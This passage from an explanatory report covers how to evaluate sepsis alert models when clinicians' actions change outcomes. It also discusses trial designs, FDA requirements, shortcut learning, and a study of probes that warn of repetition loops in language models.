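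That cost is hard to justify for every hospital and every update, but it seems reasonable for a company that sells a model to hundreds of hospitals on the claim that it detects what doctors miss. A hospital that only wants to rank patients whose doctors already suspect the condition doesn't need the as-of reference.

### What silent operation can show

In silent operation, the model runs on live data but staff don't see its scores. This shows how late the data arrive, how often they are missing and how many patients get a score, which a study of old records can miss. For example, a research database may list the final, corrected result of a blood test under the time the sample was taken, but a live model has to wait for the laboratory to report it. Silent operation also lets the hospital measure how accurately the model predicts a condition before doctors recognize it, without alerts influencing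 the doctors.

To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, the hospital needs roughly 370 patients with sepsis. If 5% of stays involve sepsis, that means about 7,400 stays.

Good results from a silent trial, in which the model runs but clinicians don't see its alerts, don't show that the alerts will help, because no clinician has had to respond to one and no patient has received antibiotics because of one. The results also reflect the hospital's current care, including the effects of any alerts from an older system.

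### When accuracy changes after launch

Once staff act on the alerts, accuracy alone can't show whether a model is helping patients. In the earlier example of a model that prevented 20 events among 1,000 patients, the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.72. The same fall might occur if a laboratory renamed a test and the model stopped receiving the result. A rule to withdraw any model whose AUROC drops below 0.75 would be sensible in the second case but harmful in the first. Steady or rising accuracy isn't a good reason to approve a model either, as the radiotherapy example showed.

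A change in accuracy is still a good reason to investigate. Balcarcel and colleagues advise measuring how consistently clinicians follow the model's recommendations. Apparently poor accuracy could be a sign of success if clinicians usually follow them, but that explanation is unlikely if they seldom do. Suppose staff in the example had acted on only 13% of alerts. They would have prevented about three events instead of 20, and the AUROC would have fallen only to 0.80, so a fall to 0.72 would need another cause.

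Hospitals should record who saw each alert, what they did next and how the patient fared, and check whether the model's inputs have changed. These records can rule out some explanations, but they can't measure the model's benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that comparing outcomes before and after a launch also picks up other policy changes and general trends over time. To separate the model's effect from these, a hospital needs to compare against similar patients whose clinicians don't get the alert.

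### Designs that recover the effect

Four designs try to supply the missing comparison, each at the price of an assumption.

| Design | Main assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise whole wards or hospitals | Alerts on one ward don't change care on another | Slow and expensive, and a few unusual wards can distort the result |
| Hide alerts for randomly chosen patients | One patient's alert doesn't change another patient's care | Staff may apply what they learn from alerts to everyone |
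| Compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold | Without alerts, risk would change smoothly across the threshold | Measures the effect only near the threshold |
| Weight untreated patients to represent everyone | The record holds every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome | Recovers the model's accuracy, not the benefit of its alerts |

**Cluster-randomised trials.** Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a trial that randomises groups of caregivers the best experiment for showing that a model is safe to deploy. This design suits alerts because a nurse who learns from them will treat all her patients differently, and randomising her whole ward puts those patients in the same arm of the trial. The trial needs a larger sample, however, because patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes. The usual correction multiplies the number of patients by 1 + (*m*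 − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number per ward and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are. With 100 patients per ward and a ρ of 0.01, the trial needs about twice as many patients.

Balcarcel and colleagues add that such trials can take years, and that patients, practice or the model may have changed by then. They conclude that trials are impractical for models that evolve continuously. This is a fair argument against running a new trial for each small update, but a weak argument against testing a product once before hundreds of hospitals adopt it.

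**Alerts withheld at random.** A hospital can instead choose at random which patients' alerts to show staff. If it hid the alerts for half of the 100 flagged patients in the earlier example, it would expect 20 events among those 50 patients and 10 among the 50 whose alerts staff saw. The difference measures the benefit of showing the alerts. The hidden group also gives the model's positive predictive value when its alerts don't affect care, which is 40%, as it was before launch.

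Each patient has to stay in the same group throughout, because the score may update every 20 minutes and an alert hidden at 14:00 would otherwise appear at 14:20. The analysis must also include everyone whose score crossed the threshold, not just those later diagnosed with sepsis, because alerts can change who gets the diagnosis.

Gower-Winter and Krempl propose assigning predictions at random, which they call intervention testing. This is more radical because it happens before anyone has trained a model. Comparing patients whom a real model flagged with those it didn't would fail because the two groups already differ. In a hospital, however, random predictions would mean telling doctors that healthy patients were in danger, so hiding genuine alerts is more acceptable.

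Their results also show that a negative finding may mean little. They tested the method on data from a fashion website that had placed some recommendations at random. In the men's section, position had a tiny effect on clicks, and the test detected it only 52% of the time, even with samples of 100,000. The simple version of the test also assumes that predictions affect everyone in the same way. If an alert helped some patients and harmed as many others, the totals would match and the test would detect no effect.

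Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that when such effects are subtle and tests are costly or unethical, deploying a model may be inappropriate unless another method can detect its influence. This seems too strict for sepsis alerts, since an effect too small for one hospital to detect could still save many lives across a country. The difficulty of detecting small effects is a better reason for hospitals to pool their trials than to avoid using the alerts.

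One way to estimate an alert's effect is to compare patients who score just above and just below its threshold, which is called a regression discontinuity design. If the alert triggers at 30, patients who score 29 are almost as ill as those who score 30 but don't trigger it. Suppose 7.0% of patients die at a score of 28 and 7.5% at 29. If risk keeps rising at the same rate, we would expect 8.0% to die at 30 without an alert. If only 7.0% do, the alert appears to have lowered mortality by one percentage point. Comparing all patients with alerts to all those without would instead make the alert appear to raise mortality, because the first group is much sicker.

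This design needs no randomisation and withholds nothing that the hospital would otherwise have shown. But it fails if anything else changes at 30, for example if the hospital also sends a senior nurse to everyone above that score. Staff who can see the score may worry about a patient at 29 anyway. That patient may also reach 30 an hour later, and the comparison is then between an earlier alert and a later one. Few patients score close to 30, but by Gower-Winter and Krempl's formula, it takes about 5,300 on each side to detect a difference between 7% and 8%, and even then the test would miss it about half the time. The result applies to patients near 30, not to those with a score of 80.

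The weighting that corrects for treatment in training can also correct a model's measured accuracy. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, of whom 50 look unwell and 50 look stable. Without treatment, 30 of the unwell-looking patients and 10 of the stable-looking ones would deteriorate. Staff treat 40 of the unwell-looking patients and 10 of the stable-looking ones, and treatment halves their risk. The record then contains 27 events, for a positive predictive value of 27%. Among the 50 untreated patients, there are 6 events in the 10 who looked unwell and 8 in the 40 who looked stable. Weighting these two untreated groups by 5 and 1.25 respectively gives 30 + 10 = 40 events, which restores the positive predictive value to the 40% expected without treatment.

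As in training, the correction fails if staff acted on unrecorded signs. Even a correct estimate shows only that the warnings were accurate. Staff might have treated the same patients without them.

### Carrying a trial result over to a new version

Hospitals update models more often than they can run trials. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use an earlier trial to calculate the best and worst effects an untested model could have (*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*). They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that when a model raises no alert, care is the same as it would have been without a model. They also assume that people rely more on a model that performs better, which helps when its prediction is right and hurts when it is wrong.

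Suppose a new version flags 100 patients for whom no one received an alert in the trial. Of these, 20 had the condition and 80 didn't, and four in each group died. Between zero and four of the 20 would die with the new version, because a correct alert can't make things worse. A false alert can't help, so at least four of the 80 would die, and possibly all of them. The total is between four and 84, compared with eight in the trial. The range is this wide because the trial has no false alerts for similar patients from which to estimate the harm such alerts do.

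The method gives a narrower range when the new model mostly agrees with the old one. In a simulation using data from an experiment with bail decisions, the researchers scored outcomes from 0 to 1. For a retrained model whose true result was 0.728, the method gave a range of 0.616 to 0.737, a third as wide as an earlier method's. When they instead lowered the alert threshold, which raised alerts from 28% of people to 80%, the range was 0.430 to 0.761.

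Trial data can contradict the assumptions but can't confirm them. For sepsis, the most doubtful assumption is that a prediction doesn't change the true label, since alerts can prevent some recorded cases and create others. An as-of reference, which is a judgement based only on the chart as it stood before the alert, would fit this assumption better because it can't depend on what staff did afterwards.

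### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats software that detects sepsis and alerts staff as a medical device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), a presentation on the agency's current policy. A 2016 law exempts some decision-support software if doctors can review the basis for its advice themselves. But in its nonbinding guidance, the FDA says doctors are unlikely to have time for such a review when making urgent decisions.

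FDA (2024) set the most specific requirements when it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, and they also apply to similar software. Manufacturers must justify the reference they use for sepsis, describe how they decided who had it, test the effect of missing inputs and report measures such as sensitivity and positive predictive value. After launch, they must monitor performance, look for the causes of any change and assess what the results mean for safety and effectiveness.

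The FDA's order doesn't explicitly require testing before doctors recognize sepsis. This is reasonable for the ImmunoScore, which is only for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. But the same conditions apply to software whose makers claim it finds unsuspected cases. The FDA could demand earlier testing under its requirement that studies reflect the "anticipated conditions of use", though the order leaves that open to interpretation. The order also lists unnecessary and delayed treatment as risks, but doesn't require manufacturers to track treatment after each score or to compare patients with and without the software.

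The FDA's broader rules are unfinished. In April 2026, MedTech Dive reported that the agency still planned to finalise its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime, which covers monitoring after launch. The final version is on the B-list of an FDA agenda for planned guidance. Guidance on AI is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The agency has also asked for public comment on how to measure performance in real use, including how to incorporate clinical outcomes, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

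A manufacturer can agree on a plan with the FDA for future changes to a device, then make those changes without a new application as long as the device remains safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes the August 2025 guidance on what these plans should contain as nonbinding. If a plan requires only that each update be accurate on recent records, an updated model could pass after learning from data that its predecessor's use had influenced.

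Van Amsterdam and colleagues find that the FDA's guiding principles focus monitoring mostly on predictive performance. They report that the European Medicines Agency's paper on AI recommends planned monitoring of predictive performance only. That paper has limited bearing on sepsis alerts, because it covers AI in the development and use of medicines and the agency doesn't approve hospital software in the European Union.

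Reporting standards set out what researchers should publish. TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test prediction models, but Balcarcel and colleagues point out that it doesn't require researchers to report how predictions and the treatment that follows might affect the model's later performance. DECIDE-AI covers the early clinical evaluation of AI decision support, when staff first use a system with real patients. Neither standard requires hospitals to monitor treatment or outcomes after the study ends.

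## What does this show about setting and testing learned objectives?

A hospital that monitors only predictive accuracy can miss three problems. The label may not capture what the hospital wanted to predict. The test may credit the model for scores that came too late to be useful. And once staff act on the alerts, their actions change the outcomes that evaluators use to judge the model.

Anyone who trains a system on a measurable objective can make these errors, but outside medicine they are often hard to tell apart. Hospitals record the time of every order, so researchers can check what a model predicted before the order was placed. They can also test a label against expert chart review, and run a model without showing clinicians its predictions to measure its accuracy when it can't affect care.

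| Error | Example | What exposes it | Would more data of the same kind help? | Would a stronger model help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | Sepsis-3 counts patients whom nobody suspected as healthy | An independent measure of the condition | No | No, it would fit the wrong label more closely |
| Badly timed test | AUROC includes scores from after the first order | Counting only scores from when a warning could change care | No, it would make a misleading figure more precise | Perhaps, but the test might not show it |
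| Feedback | A prevented case looks like a false alarm | Withholding some alerts at random | No | No |

### Why the errors need different checks

In the earlier example of a ward with 1,000 patients, a model could score perfectly against the Sepsis-3 label and still miss the ten patients whom doctors missed. With ten times as many patients, it would miss 100 and still get a perfect score. Expert review of a few hundred charts from patients with failing organs but no culture order would reveal more about this problem than a million extra records labeled the same way. Obermeyer and colleagues similarly found the error in the healthcare cost model by comparing its scores with patients' chronic conditions.

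An evaluation can use the right label but score the model at the wrong time. Yang and colleagues construct an extreme case in which a doctor's suspicions are always correct. At 1 pm she orders a test for every patient who will develop a complication. At 2 pm a model uses the orders to flag exactly those patients, whose complications appear that evening. The model's AUROC is 1, and its alerts come hours before the complications but an hour after the doctor acted. If the orders are its only useful input, its AUROC before 1 pm is 0.5. A model that detected signs of illness at noon would be far more useful, but its AUROC couldn't be higher than 1.

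Feedback makes different situations look the same in the recorded data. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose model predicts that a product will run out. The manager restocks early and sales stay flat, just as they would if demand had been stable all along. More sales figures of the same kind can't show which explanation is right.

Xie and colleagues propose storing each outcome together with the forecast, the model version, the rule for acting on the forecast, the action taken and any human override. Evaluators can use this log to identify which outcomes the model may have influenced, but they still need causal assumptions, an experiment or other evidence to estimate what would have happened without that influence. The paper is a research agenda and doesn't test the proposal. Xie and colleagues are particularly concerned about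 AI agents that store the results of their own actions in memory, because an agent may later treat those results as independent evidence.

Correcting one error can leave the others in place. Suppose a hospital withholds half of its alerts at random but uses Sepsis-3 as the outcome. Because alerts can increase the number of recorded cases, the hospital might count more sepsis among patients whose alerts staff saw, even if those patients did better.

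### Do stronger models rely more on doctors' behaviour?

Yang and colleagues prove that any model close enough to the lowest achievable error must use care-process signals if those signals add information to the other inputs. In the ward example, the lowest average error possible without the culture order is 0.199, so any model with a lower error must be using the order.

The proof is about how close a model comes to the best possible predictions, and a large model may not come close. A stronger model may also find patterns in vital signs that a simple one can't use, so that a smaller share of its accuracy depends on orders. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model is more flexible than version 1, but its AUROC fell much less when researchers counted only scores from before the first order. That is some evidence against the worry, though the versions also differed in other ways and the later tests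 were easier.

*How Should Transformers Encode Numeric Values in Electronic Health Records?* (Montgomery, Igel and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that had the names of patients' laboratory tests but not the results with models that had both. The models used the hospital records of 2.2 million people in Denmark to predict breast cancer, lung cancer and stroke up to a year ahead. Adding the results improved the predictions only modestly, and the improvement varied by disease. The researchers note that results may matter more over shorter periods, before doctors have made diagnoses and written prescriptions based on them.

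Studies of a Boston hospital's records found that values matter more for predicting some outcomes than others. *Rethinking Tokenization for Clinical Time Series* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2025) found that removing the values made predictions of death worse but had no significant effect on predictions of readmission. In *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks*, Gupta, Delaney and Russo (2026) turned the records into text and trained language models on them. Removing the numbers lowered AUROC for both death and readmission, which suggests that their main model used patients' physiology as well as the list of what staff had done.

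Larger models generally predicted better. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) had an AUROC of 0.82 for death in intensive care, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family had 0.87. But Gupta and colleagues, like Al Attrach and colleagues, varied the inputs and model size in separate experiments, so neither study shows whether the larger models gained more from measurements or from signs of what doctors thought.

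Removing the numbers is also an imperfect check. The remaining entries include diagnoses, which describe the illness as well as the doctor's opinion of it. And a model that relies on the numbers can still learn from the fact that someone ordered the test.

### Models that predict the next entry in the record

Some newer models learn to predict the next entry in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. That entry might be a blood pressure, a laboratory result or a drug order, so the models are trained partly to predict what staff will do. In *Medical world models*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that later entries in the record reflect care pathways, coding practice, access to care, how closely staff monitor the patient and how clinicians behave, as well as disease.

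These models also tend to improve with size. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (2025) describes earlier work that found regular relationships between computing power, the number of parameters and clinical usefulness. Greater accuracy at this task could come from a better model of illness, a better model of hospital routine or both.

In *TWICE*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the difference more directly than the studies that removed values. They trained a model with 79 million parameters on the intensive-care records of 127,332 patients in one Massachusetts health system. The model continues a patient's record 50 times and estimates an event's probability as the share of those simulated futures in which it occurs. Across 19 outcomes, its average AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.834 for the best conventional method. It did better on events that change care within a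 day but worse on death.

The researchers then added a treatment to a patient's record and checked how the simulated futures changed. The model reproduced the known side effects of drugs, and an inert drug barely changed its forecasts, so it had learned something about what drugs do and did not treat every order as a sign of danger. But for the measurement that a treatment is meant to correct, the opposite treatment changed the forecast in the same way as the right one.

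Lyu and colleagues say one would expect this if the model treats an order as a sign of illness. Doctors give drugs that raise blood pressure to patients whose pressure is low and not recovering. A model trained on their records can learn that low pressure follows the drug, and then predict a lower pressure when someone adds the drug to the record. As in the pneumonia example, such a model may forecast well under usual care but mislead a doctor who uses it to choose a treatment.

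The model seems to forecast both illness and care, and its good accuracy didn't mean it had separated the two. More records from the same hospitals would contain the same link between low blood pressure and the drug. With the training data fixed, running more and longer simulations improved AUROC at least as much as making the model 6.8 times larger. This comparison only measured accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a larger model would distinguish a treatment's effect from the reason it was given.

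For clinical notes, the concern is plausible but less well tested. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) points out that progress notes may mention discharge plans before the patient formally leaves. Developers can exclude later notes and delete explicit discharge terms, but less direct hints remain. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) adds that researchers often report that notes improve predictions on past data without checking whether the signals would be valid at the time of prediction. Picking up on a doctor's plan is fine if the hospital uses the model to manage beds, but it would be a problem if the hospital wanted to know which patients were well enough to leave.

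### Shortcut learning and Goodhart's law

In machine learning, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but fails in the situations that developers care about. If a model relies on recognising which machine took an X-ray, testing it at a hospital with different machines may expose the problem. Reliance on culture orders is harder to detect because doctors at other hospitals also order cultures when they suspect sepsis. The model can pass a test there and still miss the patients whom nobody suspects.

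The shortcut works less well where doctors' suspicions are less accurate. Yang and colleagues give an example in which half the patients have a condition and a model sees only whether the doctor acted. One group of doctors is right 90% of the time and the other 60%. A model trained equally on both learns to treat the doctor's action as correct 75% of the time. Its average squared error is 0.11 for patients of the more accurate doctors and 0.26 for patients of the less accurate ones. Predicting 50% for everyone would give an error of 0.25, so the model does worse than this constant prediction for the patients whose doctors most need help.

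Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Higher payments for patients with a sepsis code probably made billing data a worse measure of sepsis. AUROC over a whole hospital stay is a rough guide to a model's quality, but it can become a worse one when developers choose inputs and model versions to maximise it, because they will tend to favour models that rely on doctors' orders.

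In their survey of performative prediction, Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that the field is more than a repackaging of Goodhart's law. Some of their examples fit the law, such as a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a student's success. But they also describe a navigation system that recommends the fastest route, which becomes congested because so many drivers take it, although nobody was trying to manipulate the forecast.

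Sepsis alerts are closer to the navigation example. A doctor who treats a flagged patient isn't trying to improve or spoil the model's accuracy. In another of the survey's examples, US schools give extra help to students who are predicted not to graduate, and they want the prediction to turn out wrong. A broader reading of Goodhart's law, that any statistical relationship tends to break down when people use it for control, would cover these cases too. The narrower reading is more useful here because the remedies differ. A measure that is harder to manipulate would help against the family buying books, but it wouldn't show whether an alert had prevented a case of sepsis.

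### Early warnings for language models

Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase or pattern until they reach their length limit. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested whether monitors could warn of this before it began. Three open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Apertus, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) each wrote ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts, on subjects such as mathematics, programming and medicine. The limit was 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) per response.

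Another language model marked where each loop began, and human reviewers checked its labels on the test responses that had reached the limit. In the main test set, between 3% and 9% of each model's responses ended in a loop.

The monitors were linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity at every token. The researchers chose each alarm threshold so that no more than 5% of healthy responses in a separate set would trigger an alarm. They recorded whether the first alarm came before or after the loop began. For comparison, they included a rule that raises an alarm only when a response reaches the length limit. The probes in this table read the models' activity without changing it.

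| Model | Monitor | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length rule | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after the loop began |
| Apertus | Probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama | Length rule | 0.9988 | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama | Probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | Length rule | 0.9995 | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |
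| Mistral | Probe | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The length rule has a higher AUROC than the other monitor on Llama and Mistral, although it can never warn of a loop. Every loop runs to the limit and few healthy responses do, so length alone can classify a finished response.

AUROC was also a poor way to choose between probes. Two probes on Apertus had AUROCs of 0.9994 and 0.9991, but one flagged 19% of the 256 tokens before a loop and the other 52%. The second probe came from additional training that also adjusted a copy of the model's layers. It was only slightly more likely to raise its first alarm in time (70% against 66%), so many of its extra flags repeated a warning it had already given. Across 27 probes, the ranking by AUROC agreed only weakly with the ranking by the share of these tokens flagged (a correlation of 0.33, where 1 would mean identical rankings).

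Even random alarms had an AUROC of about 0.89, because the researchers used each response's highest token score, and responses with loops are longer and so have more chances to score high. Longer hospital stays inflated the AUROC of Epic's first model in the same way.

The probes' warnings were real but limited. When random alarms caught a loop, they came before it began 25% of the time on Apertus and 17% on Mistral, so the Mistral probe did only a little better than chance. On prompts from sources the researchers had kept out of training, the share of first alarms that came early fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. False alarms were also common because loops are rare. On the main Apertus test set, which had 116 loops among about 3,600 responses, the probe gave roughly 76 early warnings and 200 false alarms.

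De Negri and colleagues compare their results with those of Kamran and colleagues on Epic's model. In both cases, when each episode is scored as a whole, an alarm counts even if it comes after the failure is visible. Both results also depend on the starting point chosen for the failure. De Negri and colleagues date a loop from the first appearance of the pattern, before anything has repeated, and a later starting point would turn some late alarms into early ones.

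The comparison is weaker in other ways. A reader can see where a loop starts, and the reviewers kept the exact starting point for 74% to 92% of the loops, depending on the model, but nobody can date the start of sepsis that precisely. The language-model data also have no equivalent of a doctor whose suspicion the monitor could copy. The probes may instead predict loops partly by tracking how long a response has run, since loops in Apertus and Llama usually begin after a healthy response would have ended.

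The study didn't use the alarms to change what the models wrote, so it provides no evidence about feedback. If a developer used them to steer a response away from a loop, the prevented loop would look like a false alarm, as a prevented case of sepsis does. But the developer could go back to the moment of the alarm, let the model continue without steering, and see how often it loops. A hospital can't do that with a patient, so it has to compare different patients.
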